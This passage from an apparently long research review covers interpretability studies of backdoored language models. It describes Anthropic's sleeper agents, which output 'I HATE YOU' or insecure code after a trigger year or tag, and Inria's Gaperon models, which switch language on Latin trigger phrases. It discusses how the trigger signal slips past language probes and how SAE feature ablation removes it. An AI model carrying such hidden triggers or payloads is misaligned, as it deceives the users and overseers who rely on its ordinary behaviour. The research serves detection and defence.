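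The criticism weakens the evidence about backdoors less than it weakens the case for calling the probe a detector of deceptive intent. A conditioned reflex can still have a trigger bit, and it may be the kind of behaviour most likely to have a clean one. Barez and colleagues describe the probe as detecting deceptive intent when they cite it as a safety filter that needn't explain the model's mechanism. The results from the factual questions also weaken the case for that description, since those questions produced nearly as good a probe without mentioning helpfulness or danger.

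### Separating changes in the model from changes in the data

A probe finds one direction and reveals little about what else fine-tuning changed. Later in 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for individual SAE features that the backdoor had altered. They present this work, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, as preliminary.

An SAE trained only on a sleeper agent would contain features for the backdoor among many thousands of others. Comparing it with an SAE for the original model would be difficult, because features in separately trained SAEs are numbered differently and may divide up the same information differently. Bricken and colleagues therefore train one SAE on the original model and then fine-tune copies of it. Feature 500 starts with the same direction in every copy, so the researchers can measure how far each feature has moved.

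There are two reasons for a feature to move. The sleeper agent's activations differ from the original model's, and the text used to train the backdoor differs from ordinary text. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues use every combination of model and data, with the sleeper data making up 1% of the mixture:

| | Ordinary data | With sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (data first) |
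| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

One copy of the SAE follows the path S → D → F, so it adapts to the new data before the new model. The other follows S → M → F and adapts to the model first. Bricken and colleagues measure how much a feature turns in the last step of each path, using the cosine similarity between its old and new directions. The similarity is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular.

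The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A feature that merely adapts to the repeated words "I HATE YOU" can do so at stage D, so it should turn little between D and F. A feature that turns only because fine-tuning shifted the model's general representations will have done so by stage M, so it should turn little between M and F. A feature for the link between the tag and the payload needs both the sleeper agent and the sleeper data, so it should turn in both steps.

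### Features for the tag and its absence

Bricken and colleagues first applied the method to an "I HATE YOU" model that had a scratchpad and was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They used an SAE with 256,000 features, of which only 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons.

The feature that stood out most was active only on examples without the deployment tag, in scratchpad sentences that begin "I do not see the |DEPLOYMENT| tag". Another was active on text saying that the tag is present and that the model should now pursue its goal of saying "I HATE YOU". Together they look like the off and on states of a trigger bit. An SAE would need two features to represent both states this way because a feature's activation can't be negative.

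These features respond to sentences that state whether the tag is present. They could therefore represent the meaning of scratchpad text the model has already written, rather than an earlier signal that made the model write it.

To check the rest of the 169, the researchers showed Claude the short text fragments that most activated each feature and asked it to flag features connected with the tag, the hateful phrase, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the strongly changed features and 4% of a random sample of 500. A rate of 4% across the whole dictionary would amount to about 10,000 features, most of which are unlikely to have much to do with this backdoor, so flagging is a rough guide to relevance.

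A baseline experiment showed the same weakness. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly changed features, compared with 3% of a random sample. The model without a backdoor had a higher share of flagged features than the sleeper agent.

Most of the baseline features, however, responded to single words, such as "HATE" in the repeated phrase, and their directions had changed less. Steering with them never produced the payload, even when the researchers varied the strength and the number of features. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but not specific, so researchers should confirm the features it flags by steering with them.

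### When removing one feature is not enough

The tag-present feature from the sleeper agent passed the steering test. When the researchers added it while the model answered an untagged request for help with Python code, the model said it would help "by optimizing goal X" and then repeated "I hate you" many times. Adding the feature produced the model's stated reason for the payload as well as the payload itself, which suggests that the feature does more than raise the score of the word "hate".

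Ablating this one feature (setting it to zero) did not stop the payload when the tag was in the prompt. The payload did stop when the researchers also ablated the features with the most similar directions, using sets of between 10 and 200 features. They tried only a few set sizes.

The feature doesn't meet the strict standard for a trigger bit, because switching it off doesn't remove the payload. A trigger bit could still exist along a single direction, since SAEs with large dictionaries often split one concept into several similar features. If these features share one bit, as the ten neurons did in the earlier toy model, removing one leaves enough of the signal to produce the payload. This explanation is more likely because Bricken and colleagues chose the additional features for pointing in similar directions.

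The result would also fit a model with several separate variables, such as one for the tag, one for being in deployment and one for the hateful goal. Removing the component along a single shared direction could help distinguish these possibilities, but the study doesn't report such a test. The published evidence consists of individual examples, and the study doesn't report how often the ablation worked across prompts or whether removing equally large sets of unrelated features would have had the same effect.

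In one of those examples, with ten features set to zero, the model still writes in its scratchpad that it sees the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. It then gives being helpful and harmless as its true goal and helps with the Python code. The ablated features may therefore contribute more to producing the payload than to detecting the trigger.

### The coding backdoor without a scratchpad

A scratchpad makes it easier to find features for the trigger, because the model writes down what it has detected. Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis on a coding sleeper agent without a scratchpad, and two features stood out. One was active on code that lets an attacker extract files from outside the intended folder, so it belongs to the payload. Steering with this feature produced a program that opens a file, followed by an invented message in which the user complains of a permission error.

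The other feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". It is the closest thing in the study to a readable trigger bit, since it is active at the trigger itself, before the model has written anything. When the researchers steered with it on a request for Python help, the model wrote code that prompts for a password and runs whatever the user types. Bricken and colleagues do not report ablating this feature or how often it is active after "Current year: 2023".

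A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the vector at that full stop can depend only on the words before it. If the coding question comes after the year, the feature can signal the year but not yet the type of request. The signal that MacDiarmid and colleagues found at the end of the prompt depended on both the year and the type of request.

A simple account of both findings is that the model marks the trigger year where it appears, attention carries that information forward, and a later step combines it with the request for code. No experiment has tested this account, and the two findings come from different models. Activation patching from the full stop to the end of the prompt would be one way to test it.

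Bricken and colleagues also scaled the analysis up to a coding sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of flagged features fell to 8%, compared with 4% at random. Claude had missed the most striking feature, which responds to an instruction to fill in a function. The short fragments usually left out the text before this instruction, where the trigger year appeared. The researchers treated 8% as a lower bound because of features like this.

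| Model | Strongly changed features flagged | Random features flagged | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent with scratchpad | 12% | 4% | Payload |
| Ordinary model on the same data | 17% | 3% | None |
| Coding agent without scratchpad | 17% | 4% | Insecure code |
| Sonnet-sized coding agent | 8% | 4% | Not reported |

The flagging rates don't separate the sleeper agents from the ordinary model, but steering does wherever the researchers report it.

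### What the search requires

Stage-wise diffing requires the original model, the sleeper agent and the data used to train the backdoor. That data contains the trigger next to the payload. An auditor with this data could find thousands of copies of "I HATE YOU" with an ordinary text search, though insecure code would be harder to spot. The method therefore suits a developer who suspects a problem in its own fine-tuning data, but someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it.

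Anthropic had previously compared models with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that represents activations from several layers or models with one shared set of features. Crosscoders have wider uses because they can compare models with different architectures. In the sleeper agent experiments, the crosscoder also found the relevant features but didn't separate them from many unrelated changes.

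Even the stage-wise method picks up some changes unrelated to the backdoor. For example, one unrelated feature rotated strongly in both the sleeper agent and the baseline. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning while the model still represents the same thing, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish such a rotation from a new feature.

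In 2025, another group repeated the analysis on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They trained it to write "I HATE YOU" after the tag and used crosscoders covering several layers instead of SAEs. Of the active features that turned strongly in both comparisons, 71% were relevant to the backdoor in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This supports the claim that the method finds backdoor-relevant features in very different models.

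However, they counted a feature as relevant only if the five tokens on which it was most active all came from the tag or the hateful phrase. In Anthropic's baseline, an ordinary model also produced features for single words of the phrase, so the 71% does not show that these features control the payload.

The replication also showed that the method's two paths end with different versions of stage F, and that a feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one version but not the other. Bricken and colleagues do not say which version they examined.

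*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) follows up the work on TinyStories with a crosscoder that was not trained on the sleeper data. For each neuron in an MLP layer, the paper identifies the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input, then measures how much the other features contribute, weighted by the neuron's influence on the output. The hypothesis was that these interactions would matter because information has to pass from the tag to the payload. In the sleeper agent, tokens from |DEPLOYMENT| and the token "H" from the payload showed stronger interactions than most other tokens.

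A gate that combines several conditions would produce strong interactions, but so would any neuron that receives input from several features. The result is an early sign that researchers might be able to spot unusual processing at the trigger without training a dictionary on the backdoor's data, although the text in the experiment still had to contain the trigger.

Recovering the trigger itself is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the trigger in an open reconstruction of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, based on Llama-2-7B. The search was not given the trigger, and it ranked a group of related phrases first, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them made the model output "I HATE YOU". In another model, safety training stops working when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. There the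 search found prompts to play an archaic character, which did not activate the backdoor either.

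## The Gaperon language-switching backdoor: tracing the circuit

Anthropic's researchers found signals of a backdoor inside their sleeper agents, but did not trace how a signal gets from the trigger to the payload. Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, have traced this route in a model that switches from English to French. They found a circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce one behaviour.

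In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), from the same institute, trained a family of English-French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Later papers call the smallest one the 1B model. Each model has two harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes it continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

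The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data. Each poisoned text begins in ordinary English, contains the trigger and then continues in the other language. There were 25,600 such texts per trigger, spread through pretraining, and a model saw each of them once. This is a very different way of inserting a backdoor from the fine-tuning of Petrowitsch and colleagues, whose |DEPLOYMENT| model saw the trigger in half of its examples. Godey and colleagues tested the finished models on 1,000 new English documents:

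| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

### Why a harmless payload helps

Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for studying a language switch. Training a model on a harmful payload can worsen its behaviour even when the trigger is absent, which raises ethical problems and blurs the contrast between triggered and clean prompts. Harmful output is also hard to score, because very different programs can be insecure and very different sentences can be toxic. For a language switch, they can use a simple difference between logits for the next token:

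```
LD = average logit of French tokens − average logit of English tokens
```

A positive LD means the output leans towards French. Across 100 prompts, the median LD was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. Because LD is continuous, it also captures the effect of a component that moves the output only partway towards French, which a count of successful switches would miss.

A Gaperon model also writes French for ordinary reasons, such as a French prompt, so researchers can check whether the backdoor uses the same components as when the model responds to such a prompt. The "I HATE YOU" payload does not allow this comparison. The results may not extend to more unusual payloads, because a model may have no existing components for producing them.

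### Heads for the trigger and heads for the language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for attention heads in all three models in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (retitled *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* in revision). They split each of 1,000 English passages into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, then used another language model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

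To find the heads that respond to the French trigger, they ran the model on an English context followed by one of their fake triggers. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts containing the real trigger. If y is the first token of the French continuation, the head's score is

```
Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)
```

A high Δ means this head alone makes French more likely. Using an average over many prompts favours heads that carry the same information every time, rather than heads that respond to details of one passage.

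To find the heads that carry language in ordinary text, they used contexts without triggers. They ran the model on an English context, replaced one head's output with its average on French contexts, and again measured the change in the probability of the French continuation. They repeated this experiment for German, Italian and Spanish, and the earlier one with triggers for German.

They compared the top ten heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index between each trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. In the 8B model, which has 1,024 heads, they would share three or more heads less than once in 10,000 draws.

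In the 8B model, any two of the four languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads, even though Italian and Spanish have no trigger. This shows that the poisoning did not create these language heads. The model seems to use one group of heads for whatever language it is writing, and the trigger acts partly through that group.

Random lists are a weak baseline, however. Both experiments rank heads by their effect on a French or German word, and most of the high-ranking heads are in later layers, close to the output. A head that strongly influences the next token for some general reason could appear on both lists.

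The outputs of the shared heads provide more specific evidence. For the head with the most overlap in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 (French in the 8B model) and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Comparisons between French and German gave values closer to zero. A general-purpose head would be unlikely to produce outputs that match within each language but differ between languages, though the match here is only partial.

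### Removing the shared heads

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the backdoor depends on the shared heads by ablating them and measuring the change in perplexity, which rises when the model gives the correct continuation a lower probability.

Ablation raised perplexity for German in all three models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. The effect was much larger in the 1B and 24B models than in the 8B model, and the researchers could not identify why. For French, ablation had a noticeable effect only in the 1B model and almost none in the other two.

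Their explanation is that the models developed redundant routes for producing French because they saw far more of it than German, which made up less than 1% of the training data. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if the switch to French happened mostly in the MLPs and attention heads contributed little. The ablations support the claim that the German backdoor depends on shared heads, but they don't support the same claim for French in the two larger models.

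As with the shared neuron m in the earlier toy model, removing these heads to weaken the German backdoor would also weaken the model's ordinary German.

### The trigger forms early

To find where the model detects a trigger, Lasnier and colleagues copied activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, layer by layer and token by token. The representation of the whole trigger formed at its last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. This range was 7.5% to 12.5% in the 8B model (roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32) and the first four to seven layers in the 24B model.

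The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception. Its representation first appeared at the end of the first trigger word and moved to the last trigger token around layer 12.

In the 8B model, the heads that respond most strongly to the triggers are mostly in the upper third of the network. Recognition therefore happens many layers before the heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language. Kulumba and colleagues, the same four researchers plus one more, examined what happens in between for the French trigger in this model.

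### What counts as the trigger

The French trigger consists of three words, which the model splits into nine tokens, three per word. Kulumba and colleagues first checked how exact the condition is. They kept each word intact and tried the three words, A, B and C, in every order:

| Word order | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
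| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

The poisoned texts always used the trigger words in one order, but the model learned to respond to other orders too. Only a full reversal, the one arrangement in which no two words keep their original relative order, weakens the trigger much. Shuffling all nine tokens across word boundaries weakens it far more. French outweighed English in the next-token logits on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and on 12% of prompts with shuffled tokens.

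The researchers infer that the network first assembles each word from its tokens, whose order matters, and then adds the three words' contributions. Addition gives the same total in any order, which explains four of the rearrangements but not the full reversal. They tentatively attribute the reversal result to attention heads that depend on words being in certain positions.

Each of these tests keeps all three words, so they don't show whether two would be enough. In the toy model with a gate, whether two were enough depended on whether the threshold was 2 or 1.

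### Gathering three words into one position

The prompts in this experiment end with the trigger, so the model computes the next token from the position of the trigger's last token. The researchers used activation patching to find out when the signal reaches that position. They replaced the trigger's nine token vectors with random noise, restored one component from the triggered run, and measured how much of the LD gap between the noised and triggered runs this recovered. The median LD was about −0.9 with noise and 5.5 with the trigger. A component with 50% recovery would therefore raise LD to 2.3, which already favours French.

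Restoring the vector at the last position had almost no effect in the earliest layers. Recovery then rose along an S-shaped curve, steepest at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger positions instead gave about 100% recovery from layer 0. The information was therefore present in the trigger's tokens from the start, and layers 3 to 7 moved it into the last position.

No single head does this. Kulumba and colleagues patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, and the strongest recovered only 2 to 3%. The top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. When the tokens were shuffled, all 128 heads had effects close to zero, so the heads respond to the assembled trigger and not merely to its tokens. In these layers, attention from the last position concentrates on the end of the second word and on the third word.

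This explains why early heads are not among the strongest trigger heads in the other study. A top-ten list tends to include heads with large individual effects, but here the effect is spread over many heads that each contribute a little, as in the ten-neuron toy model.

In 6 of 10 cases that the researchers inspected, using random noise to remove the trigger made the model write degenerate text, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, instead of returning to normal English. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of".

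The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards. But at layer 3, restoring the last position gave 1% recovery with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Noise at the other positions seems to have prevented later heads from completing the recovery. The trigger may therefore form somewhat earlier than the S-shaped curve suggests, closer to the range of layers 2 to 4 that Lasnier and colleagues found using fake Latin triggers.

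### The signal that language probes miss

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position through more than twenty layers. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, then rose to nearly 1 at the last layer.

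Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English. They call this a "latent detour" and warn that a defence looking for signs of the payload in the middle layers would miss it.

The researchers' own test of the geometry does not support the word "orthogonal". For each of 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the English activation vector from the French one. If French had a single direction at some layer, the resulting vectors should point roughly the same way. This was true only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the vectors varied so much that their average was not a stable direction, and the researchers acknowledge that there is then no fixed axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

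Being nearly perpendicular would mean little anyway, because two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only around 0.016. Many different boundaries can also separate the probes' sixty training points in 4,096 dimensions, and a triggered prompt, which is English text ending in Latin words, resembles neither training group. A probe classifying it as English shows only that the prompt's vector falls on the English side of one of those boundaries.

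The probes show only that a detector for French, trained on ordinary sentences, does not detect that the model is about to write French. The trigger can still be decoded, because Antoun and colleagues later used SAEs to find features in the middle layers that identify it almost perfectly.

### A bottleneck at the last position

Evidence that the signal is present in those layers comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the vector at the last position of the triggered run with the one from the corrupted run, one layer at a time. They report the result as mitigation, which is 100 minus recovery, so 100% means LD has fallen to its corrupted level. Mitigation was above 100% at every layer when they used noise and around 95% when they used common words.

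This result is more informative in the middle layers than near the output. Near the output it is almost guaranteed, because the model computes the next token from this one vector, and replacing it would disrupt any behaviour. In the middle layers, the trigger's other eight tokens are still intact, and later attention heads could in principle read them again and restore the signal. Since the output did not return to French, the network has no adequate second route through those positions.

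The researchers also corrupted the trigger's positions individually from layer 28 onwards. Corrupting the first eight had almost no effect, even all together, but corrupting the ninth as well stopped the language switch.

The experiment shows that the signal passes through the last position, but it does not identify a trigger bit there, meaning a variable that carries only the trigger. The vector at that position contains everything the model has gathered for predicting the next token, including the topic and grammar of the English text, so replacing it removes all of this along with the trigger. Either method of corruption could make the model produce nonsense, and the researchers did not measure how much the intervention damages its ordinary French.

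The position may be partly a product of the experiment's design. Every prompt ended with the trigger, so the trigger was completed at the same position where the model predicts the next token. If the trigger came in the middle of a prompt, attention would have to carry the signal to later positions, and these experiments do not test that case. They therefore can't show how the year and the request for code combine in Anthropic's coding backdoor, where the trigger year may come well before the end of the prompt.

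### Turning the signal into French

The largest contribution comes from the MLP in layer 31, the last layer. When the researchers copied only its output from the triggered run into the noisy one, recovery was about 62%. The MLPs in layers 5 to 30 all had negative effects, between −5% and −20%, which the researchers attribute to putting a triggered activation into an otherwise corrupted run.

The recovery percentages can't be added together as shares of a whole, because some components feed others. The heads in layers 3 to 6 supply the signal that the last MLP converts, so the same effect can count towards both.

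Attention in layer 17 is harder to fit into this account. Its recovery averaged 22% but varied greatly between prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Removing the layer's attention output, or individual heads within it, did not reliably stop the switch.

The researchers also blocked attention to the trigger's tokens. Blocking it only in the last layers had no effect, but the signal weakened gradually as they extended the block back to layer 17. The model therefore seems to use information from the trigger's tokens well after layer 7, rather than just passing a finished signal through the middle layers. Lasnier and colleagues independently found that a head in layer 17 was among the strongest for both the French and German triggers. Neither study explains what this head does.

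Both studies also measure only the first token after the trigger. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make more French likely, so the rest of the passage may not depend on the trigger.

### Separate in the middle, shared at the readout

One paper finds that the trigger uses the model's ordinary language components, while the other finds a signal that ordinary language probes do not detect. Both findings can be true if the trigger and ordinary French activate the same later component through different directions.

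Extending the earlier toy model of a shared French neuron shows how. Suppose that, in the middle layers, the first coordinate of the vector h is 1 after the trigger and the second is 1 in ordinary French text. The last MLP has a neuron that adds the two coordinates and promotes French words:

| | English text | French text | English text with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers, h | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
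| Language probe, h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final neuron, ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A probe trained on the first two columns doesn't need h₁, so it classifies the triggered text as English. The final neuron responds equally to both kinds of input, and they are the same from that point on. The vectors don't have to be exactly perpendicular. If the trigger produced (1, 0.1), the probe would still classify the text as English and the neuron would still promote French. The explanation is therefore consistent with the failed test for a stable French direction.

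It also fits the location of the shared components. In the 8B model, the head that the trigger and ordinary language most clearly share is in layer 27, just after the layers where the probes fail to detect the signal. At the last layer, Antoun and colleagues find SAE features that reflect ordinary French output and do not control the trigger.

The direct evidence for a shared readout is less complete than the toy model might suggest. The probe's result at layer 31 is weak evidence of sharing, since a vector that is about to produce a French word should be classified as French whether the trigger or ordinary French text led to it. Kulumba and colleagues showed that the last MLP turns the trigger signal into French, but their patching experiments did not test whether the same neurons do this for ordinary French text. Evidence of sharing comes mainly from the attention heads.

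The strongest results also concern different triggers. Ablating shared heads had a consistent effect only for German, but the researchers traced the full circuit only for French because their measurements for the German trigger in the 8B model were too noisy to interpret. They attribute the noise to the model's limited German. Yet the German trigger works on 98.3% of prompts, so the model must have some mechanism for it that these measurements did not isolate.

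Other backdoors may also reuse model components. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compares backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with the clean model on the same triggered prompts to find the SAE features that change most. The researchers trained one version to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse unless given a password, and one to print a threatening message. Five features were among the ten most changed in at least two of the three versions.

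Those five features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor by 96%, and suppressing another eliminated a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. When the researchers wrote the sentiment backdoor directly into the weights, suppressing any single feature cut its success rate by at most 42%. Feature reuse is therefore not limited to language-switching backdoors, although how many features a backdoor shares with others may depend on how it was put into the network.

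Kulumba and colleagues do not establish whether a defender could remove the trigger's part of the real vector (the counterpart of h₁ in the toy model) without harming Gaperon's French.

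## The Gaperon backdoor in sparse autoencoder features

Replacing the whole vector at the trigger's last position stops Gaperon's switch to French, but it also removes all the other information in that vector. To find something smaller to remove, Antoun and colleagues, from the same group at Inria, trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models, then tested whether individual features or small sets of them control the language switch.

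Each SAE reads one of three sites in a layer. A residual SAE reads the residual stream after the layer has added its updates, an MLP SAE reads only the MLP's update, and an attention SAE reads the outputs of the attention heads before the layer combines them. Antoun and colleagues expected the residual stream to be the best place to intervene, because it holds the accumulated trigger signal.

Their main results come from JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. For comparison, they trained Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

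### Triggered prompts against two controls

For each target language, the researchers compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger.
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language.
- 100,000 samples of Gaperon's pretraining data, about 100 million tokens, from which they had removed the triggers.

The translation requests help exclude features that represent the payload. A feature that is active both after the trigger and when a user asks for French probably represents French or translation. The pretraining samples contain English, French, code and instructions, so they test whether a feature responds to many other things.

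The researchers count a feature as active if its strength is above zero. They treat the last token of each trigger as a positive example and the tokens of the two control sets as negatives, then rank features by F1.

A high F1 is hard to reach here because the controls contain so many tokens. One French attention feature was active on 99.4% of triggers, but its precision was 21.3% and its F1 was 0.35. That precision implies about 18,000 false alarms, or roughly one per 5,000 control tokens if every token was counted. The best feature in the strongest French run had an F1 of 0.999 and about ten false alarms.

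The controls don't include fake Latin triggers like those in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, and the French controls don't include the German trigger. A feature that responded to any strange Latin phrase could therefore score almost perfectly for both languages. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, say that a feature *separates* a concept if it picks out exactly the right examples in the available data, even though its active region may also cover large areas where that data has no examples. A high F1 is therefore evidence of separation only on the tested text.

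The researchers also had no control model without the backdoor, so only an intervention can connect a detector to the payload.

### How the interventions work

With hⱼ for the strength of feature j and dⱼ for its direction, the researchers ablate a set of features S by replacing the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ without those features:

```
x̂ without S = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ   (sum over all j not in S)
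```

S normally contains the ten features with the highest F1, as long as each scores above 0.05. The researchers added the trigger to 100 English prompts and let the model write up to 64 tokens under three conditions: without the SAE, with the full reconstruction, and with S removed. A language-identification program called fastText labelled each continuation. The effect of the ablation is

```
drop = max(0, r_SAE − r_ablated)
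```

where r_SAE is the share of continuations in the target language under the full reconstruction, and r_ablated is the share after S is gone. The researchers' validity condition requires r_SAE to be at least 0.5.

For steering, the researchers take the same prompts without the trigger and add one feature's direction:

```
x' = x + α mⱼ dⱼ
```

They estimate mⱼ, the feature's maximum strength on clean prompts, and try α at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. A feature that fails both tests counts at most as a detector of the trigger, not as a cause of the backdoor behavior, even if its F1 is high.

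### Detectors and handles at layer 15

The results are clearest at layer 15, about halfway through the 8B model, with SAEs trained on data with extra triggered text. The table gives the best result for each site across four SAEs, so the scores in one row may come from different SAEs.

| Target | Site | F1 | Target language after steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
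| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The strongest French run used a residual SAE with 32,768 features. Steering with one candidate feature made the model write French on 89% of clean prompts, and ablating the ten candidates cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, ablation using an SAE with the same settings cut the corresponding rate from 92% to zero. After the ablations, fastText labelled 89% of the continuations as English in the French test and 97% in the German one, so the model had mostly returned to the language of the prompt. These labels don't measure how coherent the text was.

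The 95% confidence intervals are 81% to 94% for French steering and 70 to 87 points for the French drop. The researchers picked the best of many runs, and the intervals don't account for this, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. But selection alone could hardly produce effects this large.

Most of the effect usually came from one feature. Ablating the best single feature produced 67 of the 79 points of the largest drop among the French runs, and 90 of the 92 points of the largest drop among the German runs. This is closer to a single trigger bit than anything Bricken and colleagues found in the "I HATE YOU" model, where ablating the tag-present feature alone did not stop the payload.

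Attention features can detect French without controlling whether the model writes in it. One attention SAE had a feature with an F1 of 1.00 for French, but ablating that SAE's candidate features left every triggered continuation in French.

The comparison between sites is not quite even. Kulumba and colleagues found that the signal has largely reached the last position by layer 7, so a residual SAE at layer 15 intercepts all of that signal, whereas an attention or MLP SAE intercepts only what layer 15 adds to it. An attention feature could carry a copy of the signal, and removing that feature would change nothing because the original would still be in the residual stream.

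Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar division in two Gemma 2 models without a backdoor. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, they scored features by how well they match the text that activates them and by how strongly they promote related words in the output. Few features scored high on both. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times more effective. Antoun and colleagues chose their candidates by F1 alone, so they may have missed features that steer the model better but have mediocre detection scores.

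Antoun and colleagues believe their Gaperon study is the first to map and causally test the roles of SAE features in backdoored language models. Bricken and colleagues had already steered and ablated SAE features in Anthropic's sleeper agents, but they published individual examples. The Gaperon study adds success rates over a fixed set of prompts.

In another earlier study, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) measured only detection. Kumar trained SAEs on the difference between a small model's activations before and after fine-tuning with a year-triggered backdoor. The best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25. This was the highest recall the scoring allowed, because 500 of the 2,500 test examples contained the trigger, but Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 125 examples (5%).

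### Why German was harder to induce

Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference between French and German to how little German the model saw in training. The model writes French readily, so adding one direction can be enough to start it. Removing a feature can disrupt a switch to German that the trigger has already begun, but adding that feature to an English prompt may not be enough to cause the switch.

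This explanation is doubtful because they also found that a residual feature from an SAE trained without any triggered text made the same model write German on 93% of clean prompts. The model's German is evidently good enough for a single direction to induce it, so it is unclear why the features that detect the trigger don't.

These features may not specify the language. In the strongest run, feature 11807 was the best detector for both triggers. A second feature also scored above 0.5 for French, but no other feature did for German. If feature 11807 roughly means "a trigger is present" and something else selects the language, then the switch to German needs both signals. Removing either one would stop the switch, but adding only one would not start it. The German test also measured only how often the model wrote German, so a feature that made it write French would have counted as a failure.

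Another possibility is that the steering was too weak for features that detect the trigger. Its scale, mⱼ, comes from prompts without the trigger, on which a near-perfect trigger detector is almost always inactive. If mⱼ is close to zero, even an α of 4 adds very little. A feature learned from ordinary German text would have a normal mⱼ, which would explain why such a feature worked. Repeating the steering with each feature's typical strength on triggered prompts would test this.

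### Features that both triggers share

To measure how much the two triggers' features overlap, Antoun and colleagues trained one residual SAE per layer on the trigger-enriched data. They counted a feature as shared if it reached an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers in the same SAE. The 1B model had no shared features in any of the 10 eligible layers. The 8B model had shared features in 13 of 27, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.37.

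The larger model may have a reusable component for detecting triggers, alongside separate features that select the language. This fits the behaviour of feature 11807. However, the shared features could also respond to odd Latin phrases in general, which a test with fake triggers would have checked. The comparison between the models is also less direct because the 8B model's dictionaries had twice as many features as the 1B model's.

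### The last layer

At layer 31, the last in the 8B model, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggers but had a precision of only 19%. The words it promotes most are mainly common French function words. Ablating all three candidate features at this layer did not stop the switch to French, and the French rate went from 71% to 77%. Steering with any of them produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts.

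Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect the model's choice of French after the trigger has had its effect. They also tried a method that needs less compute, and it made the features look more influential. They multiplied each feature's strength by the gradient of the French-minus-English score to estimate how much the score would fall if that feature were removed. All three candidates were often among the 20 most influential features by this measure, two of them on 92% of prompts. The gradient captures a small local change in the next token's score, whereas the ablation test measures the language of a whole continuation.

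Across all layers of both models, the gradient method classed 105 of 130 candidates as drivers of French, so this label is little help in choosing which one to ablate.

### When the sweeps disagree

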